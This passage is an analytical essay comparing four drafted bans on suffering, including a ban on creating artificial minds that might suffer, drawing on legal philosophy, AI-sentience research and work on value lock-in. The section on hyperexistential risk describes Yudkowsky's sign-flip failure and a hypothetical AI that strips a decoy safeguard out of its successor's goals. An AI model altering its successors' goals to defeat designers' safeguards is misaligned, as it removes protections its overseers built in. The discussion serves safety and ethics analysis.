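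Suppose courts cannot tell extreme suffering from moderate suffering, and they convict half of the developers whose systems suffer extremely and half of those whose systems suffer moderately. A developer then has no legal reason to make a system's suffering milder. Despite its narrow wording, Clause A would apply at random to all suffering.

A long technical law need not cause trouble if few people have to read it. Kaplow gives the example of complex rules about which routes may carry hazardous cargo. Most drivers can ignore the rules, and those who regularly haul such cargo will learn them. Similarly, only a few organisations can build the largest AI systems, so a detailed list of forbidden designs could work even if hardly anyone else understood it. Drafters could therefore make clause D highly specifiable by replacing "might be able to suffer" with such a list.

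### Rules that catch too much or too little

Exact rules also give wrong results. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that every rule generalises, so it tends to cover some cases that its purpose doesn't require and miss others that it does. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. In Schauer's sense, it works as a rule only if officials follow it even in those cases. If they set it aside whenever it gave the wrong result, it would be a rule of thumb.

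Clause A does not cover suffering just short of extreme, yet it prohibits a surgeon from amputating without anaesthetic to save a life. Clause C leads to fewer such mistakes because its wording almost restates its purpose. But whoever applies it has to work out the right answer in each case, like a police officer told to "ensure safe driving" rather than to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour. Clause B is the hardest of the four to specify because interpreters have to draw a line on intensity, compare the alternatives and judge how grave the purpose is.

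Schauer also describes a reason to make a rule wider than its purpose. Suppose people think that all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers. They might still ban all torture to protect other victims better, since a torturer could then no longer escape blame by claiming that the victim was a torturer too. This reasoning supports clause A's lack of exceptions, but it also supports a wider ban than A. Someone who cares only about extreme suffering might forbid severe suffering as well, so that people who slightly misjudge intensity still avoid causing extreme suffering.

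Officials may also find it easier to correct a rule that is too broad than one that is too narrow. Schauer notes that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems to take less authority than using the same rule to keep out a bear. If so, courts will more readily make exceptions to a broad ban than extend a narrow one. Schauer warns, however, that this depends on how much one worries about officials wrongly using their power or wrongly failing to use it.

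Breadth alone doesn't make a ban vague. A ban on causing any suffering would cover more suffering than any of the four clauses, but it would need no line between intensities and no weighing of purposes. However, nobody could comply with it, since dentists, teachers and parents all cause some suffering. Drafters therefore add words like "avoidable" and "necessary" to broad bans, and these words create most of the vagueness. A narrow ban can more easily do without them, which is clause A's real advantage.

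### The practical case for clause A

The advantage is considerable when the victims are human. A guard on trial under clause B can argue that the interrogation protected the country and that nothing milder would have worked, and the court may need secret intelligence files to decide whether this is true. Under clause A that argument is irrelevant, and the court asks only what the guard did, what the guard could have known and how intensely the prisoner suffered. Surviving victims can describe what happened, and doctors can examine them.

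There should also be fewer breaches of clause A. Nearly every farm, school and workplace causes some avoidable suffering, so inspectors under clause C would have to ignore most of it. Under clause A they could focus on prisons, armed groups and a limited number of other places. Clause A still rates only medium for verifiability, because torturers work in secret, some victims do not survive, and animals cannot describe their pain.

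Rare breaches are easier to deal with only if inspectors know where to look. Suppose they monitor a million artificial minds, of which 100 are suffering extremely, and their test flags 90% of those 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would produce 90 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

### Sentience and intensity in artificial minds

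To show that a developer has breached clause A, an inspector has to establish that a system is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad, and that it is suffering about as intensely as a torture victim. If an inspector judges sentience correctly 80% of the time and then judges intensity correctly 60% of the time, they will get both right only 48% of the time. Clause D requires only a substantial chance that the system can suffer, so the inspector doesn't have to measure intensity or be sure that the system is sentient.

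An inspector can check Clause D by examining a system's design once, before anyone runs it. Clause A covers what each copy of the system goes through, so a single inspection would prove little. A developer might run a million copies, and one that is content in the morning might be in agony by the afternoon.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so disordered that nobody can be sure she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it becomes coherent only later. Under clause D, the company is probably in breach as soon as it runs Emma, because her likeness to a human brain gives her a substantial chance of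 being able to suffer. Under clause A, an inspector would have to work out when in those millions of years, if ever, her confusion turned into agony.

For artificial minds, clause C may be easier to check than clause A, although it covers far more suffering. Under C, an inspector has to show that a system suffers, but not how much, and then determine whether the developer had a less painful alternative. The inspector may be able to learn this from the developer's own records and experiments. Clause B requires the inspector both to measure intensity and to judge purposes, so it rates very low, as A does.

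Narrowing a ban therefore makes some parts of it easier to define and others harder. Drafters of a ban on extreme suffering don't have to weigh the purposes for which suffering is caused, but they do have to decide how intense suffering must be to count as extreme. A ban covering all artificial minds that might suffer needs no such threshold, but applying it requires estimating how likely a given mind is to be sentient. Which ban is easier to apply depends on which of these questions people can answer for the beings concerned.

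### What tests could show in 2025 and 2026

No one can yet establish even whether AI systems are sentient. In *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, Elamrani (2025) concludes that existing systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, but that on some views of consciousness they might already have some form of experience.

A system's behaviour may reveal little about what, if anything, it feels. Elamrani recounts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows instructions for combining Chinese characters and produces answers that make sense to a Chinese reader outside. Similarly, an AI trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly without feeling any, and one trained to sound cheerful could be in pain and never mention it. A system's statements about its feelings are therefore weak evidence either way.

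Another approach is to examine how a system works and look for markers, which are features that some theory connects with sentience or moral status. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 essay, gives several examples that current systems typically lack:

- a body
- continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use
- certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through the system
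- certain representations of the system's own mental states
- a global workspace, which makes selected information available throughout the system

According to the essay, systems with a modest number of other markers, such as sophisticated cognition, already exist, though even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that these systems matter morally for their own sake. The essay also describes efforts to define and test for markers as being at an early stage. Such tests can identify one system as a stronger candidate for sentience than another, but they cannot give a court an agreed probability of sentience, because theories of consciousness differ on which features matter.

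None of the markers on this list measures intensity. Integrated information theory proposes a number, Φ, for how much a system integrates information, which the theory connects with consciousness. But Elamrani describes Φ as non-computable, and even a known value would not show how bad the system felt. The 2026 essay suggests that penalties could depend partly on outside evaluators' estimates of how severe the mistreatment was, but doesn't explain how they would measure severity.

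In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) calls this gap the "metric problem". To measure suffering, researchers must first know what counts as one unit of it. Metzinger proposes counting the shortest moments in which a system experiences something bad as happening to itself, and adding intensity to the measure later. But if one system had a thousand such moments of mild unease and another had a thousand of agony, the count would be the same, although clause A forbids only the agony.

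The survey of cluster headache patients showed that human pain scales distinguish poorly between the most severe pains, and those patients could at least compare their attacks with other pains. Metzinger thinks a machine might represent damage to itself in a form that humans could not even vaguely imagine. It would then be hard to say what "as bad as severe torture" means for that machine.

### Proposals to prevent artificial minds

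Metzinger responds to this ignorance by proposing a ban of the same type as clause D. It would last until 2050 and cover all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a vast and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. Metzinger also wants funding for research on artificial suffering, whose results might justify lifting the ban early or extending it. The word "knowingly" weakens the ban, because a company that avoids studying the risk can claim ignorance. Clause D closes this gap by also covering risks that an agent could have discovered with reasonable care.

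Metzinger then sets out four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences states as its own. It must be able to have negative states, which it wants to end. And those states must be "transparent", meaning that the system experiences them as simply real and cannot recognise them as representations that it has produced. If Metzinger is right, a developer could clear a system by showing that it fails one condition, but an inspector who showed that it meets all four would not have proved that it suffers, because Metzinger doesn't claim that the conditions are sufficient.

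These conditions suit clause D well, since a system that might meet all four might suffer. They would also help with clause A, because a system that cannot suffer at all cannot suffer extremely. But inspectors under clause A would still have to measure intensity for every system that developers could not clear.

Developers might try to build systems that can be cleared. Metzinger quotes Agarwal and Edelman's hypothesis that a machine could keep the practical benefits of consciousness while identifying only with awareness itself, not with a self that gets hurt. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), a chapter that responds to Metzinger, doubts that a machine could have the behavioural benefits of pain without the suffering. If that doubt is justified, clause D would rule out some useful machines that no redesign could make acceptable.

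*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's call is unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error, treating something as a kind of thing it is not. Such an error would not by itself make clause D hard to apply, but if machines could never have experiences, the clause would delay research without protecting anyone.

*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes a related principle from the institute's recent Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes designing AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The post takes this to mean that developers should avoid making sentient AI. That reading is broader than the declaration's wording, since many people believe that mice can suffer but few think mice deserve legal personhood. So an AI with the feelings of a mouse might comply with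 the declaration but breach clause D.

According to the post, the declaration is probably meant to stop companies from shifting legal blame onto their AI systems, and existing liability law could deal with this. The post argues that a better reason for a ban is that artificial minds could not represent themselves and large-scale deployment would be irreversible. It adds that sentience might emerge unintentionally, in which case a principle about what people design for may come too late.

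*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that governments can discourage the creation of artificial minds without forbidding it everywhere. Bans could be local or temporary, or cover only certain kinds of mind. Governments could also tax systems according to their markers, or make developers liable for mistreating them. Developers would have to submit each new model for evaluation before releasing it. A model with few markers could be released without further tests, but one with more would need them. Above a higher threshold, the developer would need a licence and might have to interview the model about its welfare, give it a way to leave interactions and promise to preserve its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Some developers would probably avoid the markers so that they didn't have to meet these requirements.

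With several thresholds, a small error about one system may lead to an unnecessary test rather than a criminal charge. Drafters would still have to specify what they are trying to prevent, as a reader objects in the comments. The essay warns that developers may exploit loopholes in the definitions of markers and make the markers harder to detect. A system could then pass as a mere tool and have less protection, though it suffered as much as before. Kaplow describes a similar problem in tax law, where people devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands, so the law may have to become complicated too.

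### The costs of clause D

Clause D forbids even artificial minds that are very likely to be content. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* accepts that this could be a great loss on some views of population ethics, the ethics of creating new lives, but argues that a delay of a few decades would matter little over the lifetime of the universe. That is a good defence of a temporary ban, but it doesn't justify making clause D permanent.

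Clause D doesn't protect humans or animals, so it can replace clause A only for artificial minds. Even then, it doesn't protect artificial minds that already exist, no matter what their owners do to them.

The same post calls a ban on artificial suffering alone, which would allow happy artificial minds, close to a "no-brainer". It concedes that such a ban is difficult to define, because developers would have to predict a being's overall experience. It describes both this ban and a ban on all artificial sentience as clear red lines, but doesn't list this difficulty among the drawbacks of the broader ban.

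Clause D could also delay the research that would make better rules possible. Metzinger worries that the studies needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. They might also teach malicious people how to cause it.

### Enforcing the four clauses

Clause A is easier to enforce because breaches cause outrage and most people gain nothing from them. It still rates only medium for enforcement, since those who torture often control the police and the courts. Under clause B, almost every offender can offer a purpose as a defence, which makes punishment slow and uncertain. Under clause C, there would be so many breaches that enforcers could pursue only a few, and the offenders they chose could reasonably complain that everyone else does the same.

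Enforcers of clause D would have relatively few developers to watch, at least while the most advanced systems need very large computers. But those developers could be strongly tempted to cheat. Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it makes systems learn faster. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* adds that a ban enforced only in some places might hold back the most careful developers and leave the work to the least careful. A company that suspects it has created a sentient system would also have a reason to hide this, and might not improve the system's treatment for fear of giving itself away. Even if the company came forward, shutting the system down might wrong a sentient being.

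Bradley and Saad say the most obvious way to prevent the mistreatment of such systems is to avoid creating them. They warn that this may be unrealistic, and they argue for delay until people have resolved the ethical problems. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, a companion to the 2026 essay, also favours prevention only while certain conditions hold. Prevention might end, for example, once experts agree on which systems are digital minds and how different treatment affects them, or once institutions exist to protect such minds. The essay admits that such conditions may be hard to state concretely enough to use.

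Inspectors would need much of the same knowledge to apply clause A to artificial minds. Clause D is easier to check while they lack that knowledge, but if they acquire it, one of the main reasons for banning such minds altogether will disappear.

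## How permanence changes the value of a narrow, exact wording

The third premise of the case for clause A, the ban on extreme suffering alone, is that exact wording matters more in a permanent law. A similar argument favours a narrow ban. A law that forbids the wrong thing does harm for as long as people obey it, and parliament can't repeal a permanent one. The more a ban forbids, the more likely it is to forbid something good. A permanent clause D, the ban on artificial minds that might suffer, could rule out contented ones for ever.

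But a permanent ban's omissions last as long as its prohibitions. Suppose a broad ban wrongly forbids something worth 10 units a year, and a narrow ban wrongly leaves out suffering that does 10 units of harm a year. Each mistake adds up to a loss of 200 units over twenty years and 10 million over a million years. Permanence makes both mistakes worse by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself favour either ban.

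A later parliament can pass an ordinary law against moderate suffering that a permanent clause A leaves out, but it cannot allow something harmless that a permanent clause C forbids. This is an advantage of the narrow ban only if the ban lets people add further protections and the people in power want to add them.

Later lawmakers may not want to prohibit the suffering that a narrow ban leaves out. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that values have changed in the past partly because children don't inherit exactly their parents' values. Once people can design most new minds, they can choose what those minds will prefer, and the moral norms of that moment could last indefinitely, even without a dictator. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital and warns that decision-makers may get used to arrangements that benefit them,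 such as owning AI systems outright. Moderate suffering among digital workers could then stay legal forever because nobody with power objected to it, even though clause A would have allowed a law against it.

### Whether agreement on the worst would last

Another argument for narrowness is that people are more likely to keep agreeing about the worst outcomes after long reflection than about anything else. *Better Futures* gives reasons to doubt that they will agree about the best ones. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in one chapter that people who start from different values could reason without mistakes and still reach different conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what wellbeing is and how to produce the most of it. Many people may also not want to follow where reflection leads.

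These doubts count against clause C, because deciding whether suffering is avoidable often means deciding what the alternatives are worth. A broad ban also gives majorities more chances to forbid things that only minorities value. The chapter's example is that most rich countries criminalise distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which some people value highly and which arguably do little harm to society.

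The same chapter discusses the view that goodness and badness are properties of experiences themselves, and that anyone who has a good experience will tend to believe it is good. This would make moral agreement more likely. It is at least as plausible that anyone in agony will tend to believe it is bad, because it is hard to imagine being in agony and finding nothing bad about it. Minds with very different origins might therefore agree about extreme suffering, provided they could feel it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in the view but don't think anyone should be confident in it. The view would also support only the judgement that agony is bad, not clause A's rule against exceptions.

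### Storing values as well as words

Drafters of permanent laws fear vague words because later readers may understand them differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence could largely remove this problem. They claim it would let people preserve detailed values without losing any information, and build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

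*Persistent Path-Dependence* compares writing with technology that could preserve people's views more fully. Nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology, because they wrote down too little of what they believed. An emulation of a human brain could answer such questions, and so could an AI that had discussed borderline cases at length with the people who drafted a law. When a hard case came up, officials would start a fresh copy of the emulation or AI, explain the case and ask for a ruling. The paper likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, who helped create the United States constitution, and asking them what it means.

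If this worked, a vague but wise standard could last as long as an exact rule. The stored judge would decide what "avoidable" means in clause C. Farmers and developers could also consult a copy before they acted, so the standard would guide them almost as well as a rule that settles everything in advance. Small errors in borderline cases might not matter much either. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction has to stop all the flagrant uses and interfere with very few normal activities, but it need not treat every borderline case as its makers would have.

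Exact wording would then lose much of its advantage. How much depends on whether people can choose a law's text well, preserve it and interpret it faithfully.

Preserving the text is the easiest of these. If each of five digital copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at the same place, most of them will be wrong there about once in 100,000 cases. Regular comparison lets people correct damaged copies, and keeping the copies far apart protects them from local disasters. The method works for a whole mind as well as for a sentence, so being short and exact gives a ban no advantage here. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid.

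They are less certain that interpretation would stay stable. Error correction protects stored data, but a mind that works perfectly can still change as it learns. A judge who applies an old law to a new world has to learn about that world, and in the process the judge's values may shift, as may the concepts in which the law is written. If scientists replaced the idea of suffering with several more precise ideas, even clause A would no longer have a settled meaning.

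Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Officials could use only fresh copies of the judge, give each copy the evidence in a different order, and check whether the copies agree. Less-informed copies could question better-informed ones to find out whether they had abandoned a principle or had good reasons for a new view. A majority vote would remove random mistakes, but not those that all the copies share because they come from the same mind.

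If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions arose. That would be a poor way to protect beings whose suffering people don't yet recognise. Some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes held that animals feel no pain. A permanent judge that they had created and shielded from new arguments would still deny that dogs can suffer.

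Exact wording helps here because a list of forbidden acts leaves a judge less to interpret. But clause A is inexact on the question stored judges would probably find hardest, which is whether an unfamiliar mind feels something as bad as severe torture. The copies might disagree about clause A on that question as often as they disagreed about clause C.

The safeguards also raise a moral problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some of them, such as repeatedly resetting minds, would be seriously wrong to do to humans, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They think designers might be able to build systems that such treatment doesn't harm. If designers failed, the systems guarding a permanent ban on suffering might themselves suffer. Clause D would probably forbid creating an emulated human judge at all, since such a mind might be able to suffer.

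No technology for preserving values ensures that people choose the right ones, and a foolish law would last as long as a wise one. A vague standard doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody has to decide whose understanding of "avoidable" the judge will learn. If the judge's teachers thought that chickens don't matter, clause C could leave chickens unprotected for millions of years. Exact wording loses its advantage here, but narrow wording keeps one, because people who settle fewer questions have fewer chances to get one wrong. MacAskill suggests another way to reduce the danger. A slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning may correct itself, whereas people with a slightly mistaken moral view will more likely want to preserve it. This is a reason to permanently establish a good procedure for changing the law, and to be much slower to make the law itself permanent.

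Exact wording probably matters most in the early years. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution's expected lifespan might at first be a few decades and then gradually grow to centuries and beyond. They don't claim that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as artificial general intelligence exists. During the first decades, human courts would probably interpret the ban, and powerful people would look for loopholes. A vague ban might not survive long enough for anyone to store its meaning.

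It is also uncertain whether anything could last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepted stagnation could avoid most causes of change. Over longer periods, they think contact with an alien civilisation is the most likely cause of disruption. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if several near-immortal institutions with conflicting values competed, natural selection might determine which values survived. A narrow ban would have an advantage in such a contest, because it would place fewer limits on institutions that obeyed it.

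### Deciding now or waiting

The main argument for deciding early comes from Forethought's 2026 paper on agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence. In its example, two great powers divide future resources, and the gain from a deal is what remains after each side receives just enough to make the deal worth accepting. That gain is 98% of all the resources when the two sides are equally likely to win, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when that chance is 99%.

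Waiting reduces the expected surplus even if the odds are already uneven. If both sides estimate the odds rationally, their best guess about tomorrow's estimate is today's. But a move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move towards them creates. Forethought concludes that the parties have to make such deals early or never.

The same reasoning partly carries over to a ban. Suppose a power has a probability p of ending up as the ruler. A ban would save it a loss of L if the other side ruled, and would cost it c if it ruled itself. If it cares only about its own prospects, it gains from the ban when:

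(1 − p) × L > p × c

Being tortured is terrible, and most rulers could do without torturing anyone, so L may be far greater than c. If L is 1,000 times c, the power should accept the ban until its chance of ruling exceeds about 99.9%. Extending the ban to moderate suffering would protect the ruled from lesser harms, but the ruler might have to give up much more, such as cheap labour. If the extra protection is worth only four times what the ruler gives up for it, the power should reject the extension once its chance of ruling exceeds 80%. People may therefore be able to agree on a narrow ban long after it is too late for a broad one. On this argument, the broader protections are more urgent, although people know less about how to draft them.

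The bargain has a serious gap. Because the parties don't know who will win, they have a selfish reason to protect anyone whose position they might one day occupy. But no government expects to be in the position of a broiler chicken or a digital worker, so animals and most artificial minds would have to rely on the parties' goodwill, even though these beings could make up the great majority of victims.

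Forethought's general defence of early deals doesn't apply to a permanent ban either. It depends on everyone who makes the deal expecting to benefit and nobody else being hurt, but a permanent ban binds people who never agreed to it, including everyone not yet born. Forethought also favours sharing resources because this would leave room for different ways of life. A ban deliberately rules out some of them, though this matters little if they involve torture.

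The objections to early deals apply more strongly to a ban. Forethought's main worry is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. As a safeguard, Forethought suggests limiting what anyone can stake to perhaps 10% of their future resources. This makes little sense for a ban, because someone who wants to forbid torture forever is unlikely to accept a ban that covers only a tenth of the galaxy. Another suggestion is to let a future AI model cancel deals that it judges ill-conceived. This would let people correct a bad ban, but anyone who wanted to escape a good one would know which system to corrupt.

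People can also agree on a ban for a limited time. MacAskill proposes that major new laws should lapse after a set period, for instance 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

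Forethought points out that a party that has become much stronger by the renewal date can dictate new terms, and that both parties may race to gain strength as the date approaches. A permanent ban avoids these risks, but it is reasonable only if people would learn little by waiting. An expiry date therefore suits clause D, since research on artificial minds could show that the clause is unnecessary. It is much harder to imagine a discovery that would make it acceptable to torture prisoners for amusement.

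### A ban that people can widen but not narrow

Lawyers call a constitutional provision entrenched when the constitution makes it especially hard or impossible to change. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers can amend most of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state.

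Under Article 79(3), parliament can give people more protection than these principles require, but not less. The clause has been in force for 77 years, although its principles are not exact. "Dignity" is at least as vague as "extreme suffering", and German courts have had to work out what it requires. This is some evidence against the premise that a lasting rule must be exact, though 77 years in a mostly stable democracy is weak evidence of how a rule would hold up over a million years under unknown rulers.

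The German example also shows that permanent wording can leave its protection uncertain if it is vague. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of people's communications and let bodies chosen by parliament replace the courts in reviewing it. Three judges dissented because they disagreed with the majority about how much the unchanged wording protected. Article 79(3) is also limited by Article 146, which allows the German people to adopt a new constitution in place of the Basic Law.

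A permanent clause A could have a fixed text, or one that people can widen but never narrow. With a fixed text, parliaments can still pass ordinary laws against moderate suffering, but later parliaments can repeal them. If people can widen the ban, each extension becomes as permanent as the original, so a generation that recognised the suffering of fish or digital workers could protect them for good. This corrects the worst fault of a permanent narrow ban, which is that it may permanently exclude suffering it should cover.

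Drafters of a ban that can only be widened have to define what counts as widening. Replacing clause A with clause B would extend the ban to more suffering, but it would also allow torture for a sufficiently grave purpose. The change therefore fails the obvious test, which is that everything the old text forbade must remain forbidden. Adding an exception for a surgeon who has to amputate without anaesthetic to save a life would also fail. The original text must therefore contain every exception that people will ever need, and those exceptions have to be worded exactly.

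A widen-only ban also accumulates mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each century that a majority adds an extension that does more harm than good. After 10,000 years, the chance that at least one such extension has become permanent is over 99%. Drafters could lower the risk by requiring a second vote a hundred years after the first, but even a smaller risk adds up over enough time. The ban may work well for a few centuries and eventually become the broad, permanent and partly mistaken ban that supporters of clause A wanted to avoid.

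### The danger of describing the worst outcome

An exact description of extreme suffering could be dangerous if it became part of an AI's goals. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, and argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that could cause such an outcome.

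Let V be a function that scores every outcome exactly according to human values. An AI that maximises V will avoid mass torture. But a programming error or a cosmic ray striking the computer's memory might introduce a minus sign, and that one change would make the AI maximise −V and pursue the outcomes that people consider worst. V also helps extortionists. The AI will try hardest to prevent the outcome with the lowest score, so threatening to cause that outcome gives them the most power over the AI.

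It is hard to keep an AI's design far from one that would cause an ordinary disaster, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is similar to one that could destroy it. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people without tormenting them. Fates worse than death are a small share of the possible outcomes, so an AI that contains no description of them is unlikely to cause one by accident.

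One apparent remedy is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy that makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these sheets, which would be no worse than paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to print the number rather than to harm people.

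Yudkowsky explains why this would fail. The AI would realise that the only reason anyone would produce such a sheet is that the sheet is terrible under the AI's own goal. The surest way to prevent the sheet from being produced is therefore for the AI to leave the decoy, W, out of its successor's goal, which would then be V alone.

A second version of the decoy uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have less reason to delete it. However, designers would have to choose the weight of W carefully so that the AI makes a small effort to prevent the event and spends the rest of its effort on V.

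Yudkowsky prefers to leave any full description of human values out of early AI systems, especially the part that distinguishes fates worse than death. Operators would approve the kinds of effects an AI may have, and the AI would avoid all others. If it learned from examples, people would give the single label "bad" to death and everything worse. An AI that mistakenly pursued outcomes with this label would have no reason to prefer torture to a quick extinction. Yudkowsky adds that a simple error might still lead the AI to people's real values.

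Readers of the essay object that such an AI wouldn't care whether it caused extinction or something worse, even if it had to choose between them, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who begged to die. They also object that values are comparative, so an AI can hardly learn what people want without learning what they want to avoid. The objection about indifference is weaker against a ban than against a goal, because an AI that only has to refrain from causing bad outcomes doesn't need to know which is worst unless every option it has would cause one.

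This danger is greatest for clause A, because the more narrowly and exactly a clause describes the worst outcome, the worse the result of reversing it. If an error made an AI pursue what clause A forbids, the AI would pursue extreme suffering. With clause C, the same error might lead it to cause mild suffering, though it might also cause agony. With clause D, it would create artificial minds that might be perfectly content.

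A written treaty has no plus or minus sign that an error could flip. Governments that break treaties against torture usually want confessions or obedience, not as much agony as possible. The point about extortion applies better to treaties. MacAskill describes how someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and bad things weighed 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing. But extortionists would learn little from a treaty against torturing humans. They could learn a great deal from a treaty with a technical test for agony in artificial minds, because a test that measures how much a system suffers would also show them how to make it suffer more.

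The contrast between a treaty and an AI's goals disappears if an AI enforces the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues describe making laws permanent by storing the drafters' values in an artificial mind, within an institution that would also need the power to defend itself. To enforce clause A, this mind would need the kind of detailed description that Yudkowsky wants to keep out of AI systems. Drafters could reduce the danger by giving the enforcing machines a broad list of forbidden actions and leaving the exact definition of extreme suffering to human courts that control no machines. The ban's meaning could then change as judges changed their minds or were replaced by others who disagreed with them.

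## Whether silence about moderate suffering permits it

Supporters of clause A, the permanent ban on extreme suffering alone, assume that it does no harm to leave lesser suffering out. Critics reply that a supreme and unchangeable law permits whatever it leaves out. Their charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clause A names only extreme suffering.
2. A complete code permits whatever it does not forbid.
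3. People will treat a permanent ban as a complete code.
4. Therefore clause A permits moderate suffering, on any scale and for ever.

The first premise describes the wording correctly, but "on any scale" goes too far. Some beings who seem to suffer moderately may be in agony, and a larger project is more likely to create at least one of them. If one in 100,000 such beings is in agony, and a 1% risk of agony is enough to breach clause A, the clause already forbids a company to create slightly more than 1,000 apparently moderate sufferers in one project, provided the company could have discovered the risk.

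Clause A therefore covers some large-scale moderate suffering, but only by accident and only as long as courts don't count one large project as many small ones.

### Weak and strong permission

The second premise depends on what "permits" means. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission if an authority has not forbidden it, and strong permission if one of the authority's norms also covers it. Roughly, strong permission means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, although a strong permission can also follow logically from other norms.

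Von Wright earlier held that permission was only the absence of a prohibition. He gave this up partly because nobody can list every kind of act, since new kinds appear as skills and institutions change. In a promiscuous society, for example, nobody can commit adultery. An authority that has never thought about an act has neither forbidden it nor decided to allow it. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives the example of a child whose parents have never forbidden smoking, and who cannot plausibly claim that they gave permission.

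The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made the distinction more exact. As Åqvist (2008) explains in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, they separated issuing a norm from reporting which norms an authority has issued. Someone who reports that an act is permitted may mean either of two things:

- Weak permission: the authority has not ruled that the act is forbidden.
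- Strong permission: the authority has ruled that the act is not forbidden.

If N stands for "the authority has ruled that" and F for "it is forbidden to", weak permission for an act m is ¬N(Fm) and strong permission is N(¬Fm). People may confuse the two because the formulas differ only in the position of the "not". But weak permission does not imply strong permission, just as a doctor who has not said that a patient is ill has not necessarily said that the patient is well.

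Clause A alone permits moderate suffering only in the weak sense that it forbids extreme suffering and leaves moderate suffering unaddressed. A later parliament could forbid moderate suffering without contradicting the clause. If clause A had given strong permission, the new law would conflict with a permanent one and would presumably be void.

Strong permissions also differ in how much they protect the person who has them. Von Wright calls the weakest kind a toleration, in which the authority will not interfere but does not stop others from doing so. A right adds a prohibition on hindering the permitted act, and a claim adds a command to make the act possible. Suppose someone owns a large number of mildly miserable digital workers. A toleration would protect the owner from the authority but not from activists or neighbouring states. A right would make it unlawful for anyone to stop the owner,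 and a claim would require others to supply the computers needed to run the workers.

The weak permission in clause A amounts to none of these. This answers the critics' logical point, but it does little for anyone who is suffering now. If clause A is the only law on the subject, an animal welfare group that sues a farm for causing moderate suffering will probably lose. The distinction between weak and strong permission leaves later lawmakers free to ban moderate suffering, but the animals benefit only if those lawmakers do so.

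### Closure rules

A closure rule settles every case that a legal system does not otherwise mention, usually by allowing whatever the law does not forbid. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that every legal system contains such a rule by definition. On his view, if someone demands a service from a neighbour and no law gives them a right to it, the law already settles the dispute in the neighbour's favour. Applied to clause A, this would mean that the law already settles the case in the farm's favour.

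Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a rule that is true by definition cannot decide anything. If "permitted" only means "not prohibited", the closure rule means only that whatever is not prohibited is not prohibited, so it gives the farm no guarantee or protection. If judges have a duty to reject claims that no law supports, some authority must have imposed it, because the duty does not follow from the meaning of "permitted".

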